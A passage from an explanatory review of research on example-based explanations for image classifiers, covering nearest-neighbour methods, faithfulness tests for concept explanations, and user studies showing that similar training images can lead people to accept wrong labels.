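| Total | 800 | 200 | 80% |

When all five neighbours support a decision, the probability that it is right rises from 80% to 90%, and otherwise it falls to 40%. Disagreement is therefore more informative here. But all five neighbours support 80 of the 200 wrong decisions. The probabilities also depend on the classifier's accuracy. In an experiment where half the decisions are wrong, as in many user studies, the same agreement rates would give 69% and 14%.

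A third design shows one image from each of several likely classes. Nguyen and colleagues used it in one version of their bird experiment, while the other version showed five images from the predicted species. The labels always differ because the design requires it, so their disagreement proves as little as the agreement among three lorikeet images. But this design does let people compare the bird with the alternatives.

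Several automatic methods use the labels of unrestricted neighbours to detect errors. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds the 75 closest training images at every layer of the network and counts those whose label differs from the candidate label. A high count suggests that the candidate label is wrong. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a trust score based on distances. The method removes outliers, then divides the distance from the classified image to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. If the nearest sparrow is 2 units away and the nearest finch is 3, the label "sparrow" scores 1.5 and "finch" scores 0.67.

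The trust score identified correct decisions better than the classifier's own confidence when each item had a small or moderate number of features, but it worked less well on long lists of activations like those of image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on truly ambiguous images, so a high score does not guarantee a correct decision.

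Neighbours may also add little to what the viewer already knows. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that signals measuring how clearly an image falls into one class add little information beyond the network's confidence, which already reflects this. If the screen shows "98% confident", five agreeing neighbours should change the viewer's judgement less than the table suggests. Shin and Kim did gain information by measuring how typical an image is of its predicted class in aspects that the main patterns of activation leave out.

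Data from three large image models support the idea that a picture's neighbours, the training images most similar to it, carry information about whether it will be classified correctly. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compared the 50 nearest training images that each model retrieved for the same picture. Simple classifiers built on the three models were all correct for 24.1% of pictures when the lists overlapped by less than 10% on average, and for 68.3% when the overlap was at least 40%. These figures also show how much the neighbours depend on the model. Concept images from one model may reveal very little about another, even if both were trained to recognise the same things.

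Matching labels don't guarantee matching content. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested several similarity measures on images, texts and tables. With cosine similarity at the last hidden layer, the nearest training example had the predicted class in about 89% of cases. The researchers then randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained new classifiers on these. For correct decisions, the nearest example came from the same original class in only about 64% of cases. The example given to explain why a cat was put in group A might therefore be a frog that also belongs to group A.

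Hanawa and colleagues recommend another measure, which compares how strongly and in what direction each example would change the network's internal numbers in further training. The nearest example by this measure had the predicted class in 99.6% of cases. But the measure uses each example's label, which makes examples with the same label score as more similar. As with COLE, part of the agreement comes from the measure itself, so it is weaker evidence of a correct decision than agreement under a measure that ignores labels.

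### How faithfully concepts reflect the computation

So far, the viewer has assumed that the images reflect what the network computed. For methods that split activations into concepts, researchers can measure how far this is true. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja tried to reproduce a network's output from the explanation alone. They multiplied the amount of each concept by its stated importance, added up the products for each class and converted the sums into probabilities. The error, which ranges from 0 to 1, is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities and the network's own. If the network gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", and the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

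They applied this to a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, using seven methods with five concepts per class. For comparison, they also scored the network's own weights and two random explanations. The table shows these and three of the seven methods. The sparse autoencoder learns a single dictionary of concepts for all classes, much like FaCT's, and describes each list of activations with a few of those concepts.

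| Explanation | Error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 0 | 100% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Correct concepts, random importance | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| Random concepts, random importance | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. CRAFT's error is almost as large as that of random concepts. The test is somewhat harsh on CRAFT, because its importance numbers are shares of variance and were never meant as weights in a sum. CRAFT did point to the network's top class nine times out of ten, but this is weak evidence in its favour, since correct concepts with random importance did so even more often. On another network, InceptionV3, CRAFT's sums pointed to the network's top class only 8.4% of the time in a 2025 version of the paper.

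One cause is that most of these methods look for the concepts of a class only in images of that class. The concepts for "bus" therefore poorly describe pictures of boats, although the network computes a "bus" score for those pictures too. For HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja also left out the remainder, because no example image can illustrate it. Using more concepts doesn't reliably help. HU-MCD and its predecessor MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while CRAFT and three other methods barely improved or got worse.

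The error can also be large in practice. For a network that estimates age from faces, even the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's own estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimates were off by 5.14 years. These tests cover only the last layer, and they concern the concepts and their importance, so they don't measure how faithful plain nearest-neighbour images are. But they do give a viewer who sees crops of rails with the note "96% important" good reason to doubt the number.

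### The choice of image set and the number of concepts

An explanation also depends on the images available to illustrate it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. They used a simple method that approximates the classifier's predictions from labelled concepts. The method explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but by plaything and road when it used Pascal.

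A second method, which labels each unit with the concept that activates it most consistently, also gave different results for the two collections. The labels were very different for 60 of 123 units, and one unit changed from "pool table" to "horse". TCAV's directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 between the two collections, so they had almost nothing in common. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that these differences arise from the contents of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

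Concept images depend on the collection searched, a problem also found in research on named concepts. A search can't return an ice rink from a collection that has none, and changing the collection changes how often each feature turns up by chance. That research recommends a collection that resembles the training data, which helps explain what the network has learned but won't reveal a feature that every training image shares.

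Another finding casts doubt on whether networks build their decisions from the named concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect these concepts from a standard network's activations, and these did much worse than the scene classifier did at recognising scenes. The median score, corrected for how common each category is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. One explanation for "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom itself, so it seems unlikely that the network recognised the room by first recognising these things.

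They also tested how many concepts people can handle. Each of 125 online participants saw ten photographs and guessed which of four scenes the classifier had predicted for each. Some got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 named concepts and marked which were present. Others got ten example images per scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
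|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When participants could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32. This is a rule of thumb, since recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, the share of correct guesses hardly changed, and nobody had to work with 64. The limit is for concepts shown as words that people tick off one at a time, and it is probably lower for concepts that each take several images to convey.

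## When similar images make wrong decisions look right

When a classifier mislabels an image, the search for similar images still returns the closest training images it can find. These often look very much like the mislabelled image, because that resemblance caused the mistake. A viewer who takes the resemblance as support for the label will accept a wrong decision. Researchers first looked for this effect with handwritten digits, where every participant could see the right answer.

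### Misread digits

Ford and colleagues ran two experiments, with 349 people in total, on how people judge a network that labels handwritten digits. In both, people rated the network's errors as more correct when they saw similar digits from the training data. They also trusted the network less once its error rate rose above about 4%.

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) report three studies that compared people's judgements with and without neighbours at error rates between 3% and 60%. They selected the neighbours with COLE-HP. Neighbours again made errors seem "less incorrect", but they didn't change how people judged correct labels or increase trust in the network. According to Ford and Keane, people still recognised the errors as errors. The same research group ran all these studies on the same type of digits,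 so they aren't independent replications.

Viewers who give an error a higher rating aren't necessarily mistaken. Neighbours can show why a network made an error, such as taking a 6 for a 0, and someone who understands the error may rate the label a little higher. Kenny and colleagues asked separately how reasonable each decision was, but a rating of correctness can still partly reflect how reasonable the error seemed. Adults who have read digits since childhood also hardly need three neighbours to tell a 6 from a 0, and the ratings don't show whether anybody would have acted on a wrong label.

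### Digits that the viewer can't read

The experiment with Kannada digits removed this advantage. Ford and Keane had 96 English speakers judge 21 familiar digits and 21 Kannada ones. In each script, the network had labelled 12 correctly and 9 wrongly. Before each half, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name, so they had some idea of what each symbol should look like.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
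|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the neighbours for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on a wrong label | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |

On average, people rated wrong Kannada labels slightly above the midpoint, so they leaned towards accepting them. The percentages apparently leave out neutral ratings. The 96 participants made 1,152 judgements of correct labels in each script, but Ford and Keane's counts cover only 1,144 for familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada. If the percentages for wrong labels also leave out neutral ratings, more than half of the remaining ratings of wrong Kannada labels accepted the label. People spent no longer on these labels than on misread familiar digits, and they found the neighbours about equally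 helpful for both.

But every participant saw three neighbours with every label, so the experiment shows what happens when people don't know the symbols, not what the neighbours contributed. Without the neighbours, people might have missed just as many errors, or more. Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar script, but their design doesn't support that conclusion. Their data do show that seeing three neighbours doesn't make up for being unable to read the digits. *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a doctoral thesis, proposes changing the neighbours to suit people who don't know the symbols.

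### Everyday objects and dog breeds

The 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people saw three lorikeets beside a bird labelled "lorikeet", did include a comparison group. Of 320 lay people recruited online, 161 did an easy task, judging labels for ImageNet pictures, which mostly show everyday objects and animals. The other 159 did a hard task, judging labels for dogs of 120 breeds. Each person accepted or rejected 30 labels from ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same type as ResNet-50.

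All participants saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence in it. One group had nothing else to go on when they decided. Another also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and other groups saw heatmaps. A third of the pictures were ones that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the network. Among the unaltered ones, half the labels were right and half were wrong:

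| Task | Information | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Confidence only | 85.62% | 60.80% |
| ImageNet | Confidence and neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% |
| Dog breeds | Confidence only | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Dog breeds | Confidence and neighbours | 79.56% | 33.01% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours judged both right and wrong labels slightly more accurately. The difference for wrong labels is only 2.5 percentage points and rests on roughly 300 judgements per group, so it could easily be due to chance. For dog breeds, people shown neighbours accepted about 4 points more of the right labels but nearly 9 points more of the wrong ones, for a total of 67% of wrong labels accepted. They were therefore worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

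Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the errors by the network's confidence in the wrong label. The next table shows how many of these labels people rejected.

| Network's confidence in its wrong label | ImageNet, confidence only | ImageNet, with neighbours | Dogs, confidence only | Dogs, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 32.8% | 24.6% |
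| 80% or more | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25.9% | 18.8% |

The benefit on ImageNet comes almost entirely from the errors made with low confidence. The bird labelled "lorikeet" was a bee-eater, another colourful species. Even its nearest lorikeet neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so a viewer who knows nothing about birds can notice the error by comparing the images.

With dogs, showing neighbours reduced the number of errors people caught at every level of confidence. The largest drop was again among the low-confidence errors, where the score on the screen already gave people a reason to doubt the label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the neighbours often belong to a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog in place of a Gordon setter. A lay person sees that the colour, coat and head shape match, and accepts the label. The detail that separates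 the two breeds may be visible in the photographs, but only someone who knows about it will look for it.

Participants in the neighbour groups said they knew the class in 82% of the ImageNet trials and 39% of the dog trials. In the dog trials, including those with altered pictures, their judgments were no more accurate for breeds they said they knew (56%) than for breeds they didn't (58%).

ResNet-34 labelled only 73% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2021, so people using a current one would see fewer wrong labels. But the remaining errors are probably more often between classes that look alike, as with the dogs, so the typical error may have become harder to notice.

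### Why a close match is weak evidence

The neighbours mislead because the search picks out the best matches. Suppose a breed has 1,000 training photographs, and on average 1 in 100 of them looks so much like a given dog of another breed that a lay person can't tell the difference. Three photographs drawn at random would all look that similar only about once in a million draws, so a viewer who thinks the three neighbours are ordinary members of the breed will find the match overwhelming. But the search goes through all 1,000 photographs, which contain ten such look-alikes on average. If it ranks the photographs roughly as a person would, it can fill all three places with look-alikes more than 99% of the time. Three close matches are then almost as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, so they are very weak evidence that the label is right.

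The network got the label wrong because the picture's activations resembled those of the wrong class. The search uses the same activations to find the neighbours, so they also aren't independent evidence for the label. The viewer can notice a difference that the network missed or gave too little weight. People could do this with the familiar digits and with the lorikeets, but much less often with Kannada digits or similar breeds.

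One detail of the study by Nguyen and colleagues supports this account. Before each question, all participants saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it, so even the comparison group knew roughly what the breed looked like. Participants who were shown neighbours also saw three photographs chosen for their closeness to the dog in question, and they caught fewer errors.

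Resemblance may not be the only reason people accept wrong labels. In the dog task, one heatmap method did as much harm as similar images, and people who used it rejected only 32.48% of the wrong labels. A heatmap shows no other dogs, so it can't mislead through resemblance. Some people may accept a label more readily when any explanation comes with it. But the effect varies between heatmap methods, and users of another common one rejected 39.47%, close to the comparison group. The study can't separate the persuasive effect of similar images from that of explanations in general.

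Nguyen and colleagues also estimated each group's accuracy on the natural mix of dog photographs, where most labels are right. People shown neighbours were the most accurate group at 82.88%, compared with 81.14% for a simple rule that accepts every label with at least 50% confidence. About 71% of the photographs in this mix had a correct label with high confidence, and neighbours raised the acceptance of these from 87% to 97%. The same images can therefore improve overall accuracy while increasing overreliance.

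### Experts who abandon correct answers

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowledge of the subject protects people from being misled by similar images, since experts might see differences that lay people miss. The study had 136 participants, most recruited for their interest in birds or nature. A short identification test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. For 42 of the experts and 25 of the non-experts, the explanation was the three most similar training images. The others read a sentence describing the bird's features.

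The researchers used a score called relative self-reliance to measure whether people are right to stick to their own answer. It is the share of cases in which a person kept their first answer, out of all cases where that answer was right and the AI's was wrong. If an expert names ten birds correctly, the AI contradicts each answer with a wrong species, and the expert keeps the correct answer six times, the score is 0.6. A matching score, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

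Spitzer and colleagues called a set of examples correct if all three images came from the species the AI had predicted, even if the prediction was wrong. They called a set incorrect if at least two of the three images came from other species. Participants didn't see the species names of the examples, so they had to recognise the birds or compare them by eye.

When the AI was wrong, experts had a self-reliance score of 0.57 with the mismatched sets and 0.29 when all three examples came from the predicted species. A score of 0.29 means that experts who had identified the bird correctly gave up their answer about seven times out of ten after seeing three consistent pictures of the wrong species. With written explanations, experts instead kept their correct answer slightly more often when the sentence described the predicted species correctly.

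The gap between 0.29 and 0.57 may arise partly because mismatched examples supported the experts, and not only because consistent ones undermined them. When the AI was wrong and the set was mismatched, the three images showed a mixture of species in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, all three must have come from a single species that the AI had not predicted, and sometimes this was the true one. For example, the AI labelled a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, and all three examples were Tennessee warblers, so an expert who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" saw three pictures that confirmed it. A group that saw the AI's answer without examples would have helped to separate these two effects, but the study had none.

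The experts' reaction may also have been more sensible than it looks from the scores. When a search covers all classes, neighbours that agree with the prediction are usually evidence that it is right. The researchers removed this connection by giving each person three birds for every combination of right or wrong AI answer and matching or mismatched examples. Participants couldn't use agreement between the examples and the prediction to tell whether the AI was right, and they got no feedback from which to learn this. The AI was also wrong on half of the birds in the experiment, but it was right on 1,609 of the 1,864 pictures the researchers chose them from. Trusting the AI when the examples agreed with it would have worked better for the experts on that larger collection than it did in the experiment.

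The non-experts' self-reliance hardly depended on the examples, but this is weak evidence because it rests on few cases. Those who saw example images had identified only about 8% of the birds correctly on their own. If that share was similar for the birds the AI got wrong, the 25 people together had a correct answer to keep in only about a dozen cases. The matching score, for switching to the AI's answer when it was right, is more informative for this group. It was 0.26 higher when all three examples came from the predicted species than when they did not. Consistent examples seem to push people towards the AI's answer in general, which helps when that answer is right.

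### When neighbours affect what people see in the picture

People who accept a wrong label may see the picture differently, or they may just defer to the AI. In the experiment in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, 149 participants went through three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they decided for themselves whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what it had been. From the second block on, one group also saw the four nearest neighbours of each picture.

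The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's choices. In the last block, the group with neighbours made 14.3 correct predictions out of 20 on average, compared with 12.8 for the other group. In the first block, before any neighbours appeared, the two groups had scored almost the same. The improvement was modest, since someone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14. As one would expect, the neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class the classifier chose. When few of them belonged to it, the group with neighbours did worse than the other group.

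Meanwhile, the same people became worse at classifying the pictures themselves. They were right 98.9% of the time without neighbours, but only 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, when they saw neighbours. The comparison group stayed at about 98% throughout. For two of the pictures, 99% of the comparison group gave the right answer, but only 73% and 56% of those who saw neighbours did. Nearly everyone could classify these pictures without neighbours, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors.

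The researchers suggest that seeing a picture among its neighbours may change how people perceive it, so that they start to classify like the machine. The drop is clear, but its cause is less certain. Participants answered two similar questions about each picture, and with a row of baseball scenes underneath, some may have answered the first question with the second in mind. Others may have used a looser definition of "about baseball". People's answers also shift towards the neighbours, and so towards the classifier only when the neighbours agree with it.

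The researchers chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. They also found the neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the network's 4,096 activations, which can't preserve all the original distances. The effect would probably be smaller with ordinary pictures and an ordinary search. It is still a practical reason to record people's own judgement before showing them similar images, as Spitzer and colleagues did with the birds.

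### Examples that take part in the decision

In most of these experiments, a separate search supplied the images after the network had made its decision. Errors might be easier to spot when the examples are part of the computation, as in ProtoPNet. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that reaches its label through a series of yes-or-no comparisons with prototypes. For each network, 50 participants saw a bird and the parts of it that the network had matched with parts of training images, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The researchers left out all species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

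Participants believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Heatmaps from two other methods did no better: participants believed 57.6% and 67.2% of the wrong predictions on the same bird dataset. The networks date from before 2022 and more accurate versions have followed, but the study tested how people judged the matches.

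Kim and colleagues interpret these results as confirmation bias, a tendency to find support for a claim one has just been given. This interpretation fits ProtoTree better than ProtoPNet. Participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Its matches may have failed to reveal its errors without making them especially convincing. The study had no comparison group without explanations, because participants didn't see species names and would have had nothing else to judge.

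Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked to them. Their ratings had almost no relationship with ProtoTree's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the researchers found no reliable relationship for ProtoPNet either. A pair of wings that the network scored as a strong match could look like a poor match to a person, and the other way round. So although the prototypes do produce the score, that is of limited use to viewers, who can't see which resemblances produced it.

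People did better when they could compare explanations. In a second task, they saw the matches for four candidate species side by side, still without names, and had to pick the correct species. With ProtoPNet, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time for birds that the network had classified correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. With ProtoTree, where they had to work through the last two comparisons themselves, they chose correctly only 33.8% of the time. A match that looks convincing on its own may be no better than the match for another species, but a viewer who sees only the predicted class can't tell.

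## Which images help people reject wrong decisions

When viewers see only close matches from one class, they have nothing to compare the resemblance with. Researchers have tried to provide a comparison by changing which training images appear or by marking what matches in them. Testing whether this works also requires measuring how often people reject correct decisions, because people can catch more wrong labels just by rejecting labels more often.

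### Typical members of the predicted class

When a network misreads an untidy digit, COLE-HP retrieves similarly untidy training digits, which tends to make the error look more correct. Ford and Keane developed feature-guided neighbour selection (FGNS) to show typical digits instead. Even someone who can't read the Kannada script may then notice that a digit labelled 4 doesn't look like a normal 4.

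The program prepares each class in advance. It takes 1,000 training images and finds the areas that matter most in each with LIME, a technique that alters parts of an image and records how the network's output changes. It keeps the areas that turn up often across the class. It then uses a technique called SAGE, which blanks out each area in turn and measures how much the network's confidence changes across the class, and drops the areas that have little effect. It sorts the remaining areas into seven groups by shape, keeps the most important one from each and removes near-duplicates. The areas that are left serve as masks. The program also computes a prototype, an image in which each pixel has its median brightness across the class.

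It then compares training images from the predicted class with the prototype, but only inside the masks:

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is a training image, P is the prototype, and Mᵢ is a mask with 1 inside the area and 0 outside. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, the squared double bars mean squaring the results and adding them up, and ρ is a constant that Ford and Keane set to 1. Suppose a mask covers three pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the prototype. A training image with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 in those pixels scores 0.01, and one with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.50. The viewer sees the three images with the lowest scores.

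This formula doesn't include the classified image, so that image affects the choice only through its predicted class, unless the program first narrows the candidates to the image's near neighbours. The three chosen images therefore show what the class usually looks like, but little about why the network put this particular digit in it.

In the user study, 98 English speakers judged 36 labels for Kannada digits, half of them wrong. The digits came from six classes that the network often confuses. One group saw three neighbours chosen by COLE-HP and the other saw three chosen by FGNS.

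| | COLE-HP | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Labels judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

People who saw typical digits rated wrong labels 0.34 points lower, while their ratings of right labels were almost the same. General distrust of the system would have lowered both ratings. The improvement is moderate, about 0.6 of the standard deviation among participants, and people didn't seem to notice it. They found the typical digits no more helpful than the close ones and trusted the system no more or less.

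Both groups saw examples, so the study can't show whether typical digits work better than no examples. It also used a single dataset of clean, centred digits, which suits the method unusually well because the median of a thousand centred 4s still looks like a 4. The median of a thousand dog photographs would be a blur, and Ford and Keane expect the method to be less effective on natural images.

### One image from each likely class

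Even a typical example can mislead people if another class looks almost the same. An elegant tern closely resembles a typical Caspian tern, and a lay person who sees only Caspian terns may not know that other species are possible. PCNN (probable-class nearest neighbours) also shows images of those other candidates.

Nguyen and colleagues also used example images to correct the classifier. They trained a second network, the comparator, to score from 0 to 1 how likely two images are to belong to the same class. Its training included many difficult pairs, such as a photo of a bird and the closest match from another species that the classifier rated as likely. For a new picture, the program takes the ten most probable classes, finds the nearest training image in each, and multiplies each class's probability by the comparator's score for that image.

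The slides for *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues) give the example of an elegant tern image. The classifier gave "Caspian tern" a probability of 64% and "elegant tern" 31%. The comparator scored the nearest Caspian tern image at 0.33 and the nearest elegant tern image at 0.99. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 21% and 31%, so the label changes to "elegant tern", which is correct. Across the bird dataset, this step raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%.

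In the bird experiment described earlier, 33 lay people saw five images of the predicted species, while another 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable species. Both groups judged whether the predicted label was right.

| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
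| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Share of all labels accepted | 85.15% | 64.81% |

The difference in overall accuracy slightly overstates the benefit, because the group that saw a single species happened to get more wrong decisions (53% of its labels, compared with 50%). If half of its labels had been wrong, that group would have scored 56.6%, and the gain would have been about 8 points instead of 10.

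People who saw five species accepted far fewer labels, both right and wrong, so part of this gain could come from caution. A simple model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, can estimate how much. The model assumes that people form an impression of how well each label fits and accept the label if the impression is strong enough. It also assumes that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong labels, with a higher average for right ones. In this model, people who become more cautious need a stronger impression to accept a label, but they don't get better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

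If the people who saw one species had been sceptical enough to reject 49% of the wrong labels, as the people who saw five species did, the model predicts that they would have accepted about 72% of the right ones. The people who saw five species accepted 80%. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, greater scepticism alone would have raised accuracy from 56.6% to about 61%, but the five-species group reached 64.5%. So roughly half the gain came from greater scepticism and half from a better ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. This is only an estimate from two small groups, but scepticism clearly doesn't explain the whole improvement.

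Viewers had a good chance of seeing the right answer among the alternatives. Before the comparator's corrections, the classifier's first choice was right for 85.86% of the bird pictures, and its top five choices included the right species for 97.48%, so about 82% of its mistakes would come with a picture of the true species. A viewer can see that the elegant tern is a better match without knowing what separates two terns. When the true species isn't among the five, the viewer can only notice that none of them fits well.

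In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the gain was smaller, with people's overall accuracy rising from 63.55% to 69.21%. Nguyen and colleagues report that people again caught more of the errors. But the overall figures don't show how many correct labels people rejected, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from people being more inclined to reject any label. Neither experiment had a group without example images.

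### Marked parts that match

A viewer may also miss an error because nobody has pointed out what to compare. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* tested whether marking the matching parts helps. The screen showed up to five neighbours from the predicted class, each with five pairs of small boxes. Each pair linked a part of the classified image to a part of the neighbour.

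The researchers built two versions of this classifier, which match patches differently when re-ranking the nearest training images. EMD-Corr compares the patches directly and looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference, giving more weight to important patches. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find corresponding points in the two images, such as the beak in each, then measures how similar the patches around them are. In both versions, the five marked pairs are also the ones that determine the neighbour's rank.

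About 60 lay people tested each display on birds, and about 60 others tested it on everyday ImageNet pictures. All had first passed a practice test with no mistakes. They saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and before each bird question they saw six photographs of the predicted species. Half the labels were right. The table shows the results for birds. The separate figures are rounded and, where necessary, calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of labels accepted.

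| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 90% | 41% | 65.5% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 96% | 33% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 93% | 35% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes shown | 85% | 50% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 93% | 39% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes shown | 86% | 53% | 69.7% |

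Choosing the neighbours by their matching patches made little difference when the boxes were hidden. When the boxes were shown, the share of wrong labels that people rejected rose by about 15 percentage points, and the share of right labels they accepted fell by 7 or 8.

The boxes seem to have made people more cautious, and there is no sign that they helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. According to the model used above for PCNN, if people without boxes had been strict enough to reject as many wrong labels as people with boxes did, they would have accepted about 86% of the right labels with either version. People with boxes actually accepted 85% with one version and 86% with the other. Overall accuracy still rose because most people accepted too many labels for a test in which half were wrong.

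One explanation the researchers offer is that people may trust the label less when they see that some boxes fall on the background or on uninformative parts of the bird. In one case, both the plain search and CHM-Corr labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the boxes rejected it. The researchers point out that the CHM-Corr neighbours were also more varied, so the boxes may not be the only reason.

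Someone who rejects a label because a box covers a branch is judging the classifier's reasons, and the label may still be right. The suspicion has some basis, because the boxes reflect what this classifier used to rank its neighbours. On these test pictures, the classifier was 83.3% accurate using patches it chose itself, which need not be on the bird, and about 81.5% accurate when the researchers made it compare five body parts that bird guides recommend. We can infer little from this about whether its own patches would work in other places.

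Boxes had no clear benefit on ImageNet. People who saw no neighbours did best, with an overall accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for plain neighbours and 77.2% and 78.9% for the two displays with boxes. Most of the difference came from wrong labels, which people without neighbours rejected about 71% of the time and people with plain neighbours rejected about 56% of the time. But each classifier had its own set of pictures and mistakes, so the group without neighbours may have had easier errors to spot. The comparison between hidden and visible boxes is less affected by this problem because both use the same classifier.

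### Examples of the intended class in a drawing game

In the experiments described so far, the viewer has to work out whether the label is right. In the online game QuickDraw, a neural network tries to recognise what players draw, and players already know the right answer because the game tells them what to draw. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface*, showed 1,150 players examples from the network's training data. Normative explanations showed drawings of what the player was asked to draw, while comparative explanations showed similar-looking drawings from other classes.

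When the network failed to recognise a drawing, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and considered it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve their opinion of it. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised players.

A display that exposes the network's limitations could be better for someone who has to catch errors. A player who sees that the network mixed up two quite different drawings learns something useful about it, even if they come away with a worse impression. But the study measured impressions, and players had no wrong label to accept by mistake. Showing examples of the intended class also requires knowing what the user intended, which isn't possible with a photograph of an unknown bird. This large study supports a distinction between examples that explain what was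 expected and examples that explain a confusion, but it doesn't show which of them improves judgement.

### Examples with true labels in tables and texts

The clearest report that examples can reduce overreliance comes from outside image classification. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people AI advice as they either judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed a person's profession from a biography.

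Participants first answered 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases again with the AI's answer and an explanation, and talked through their reasoning as they went. For half the cases, the explanation showed the two most similar people in the training data, with their true labels and the AI's predictions for them. For the other half, it showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the AI's answer.

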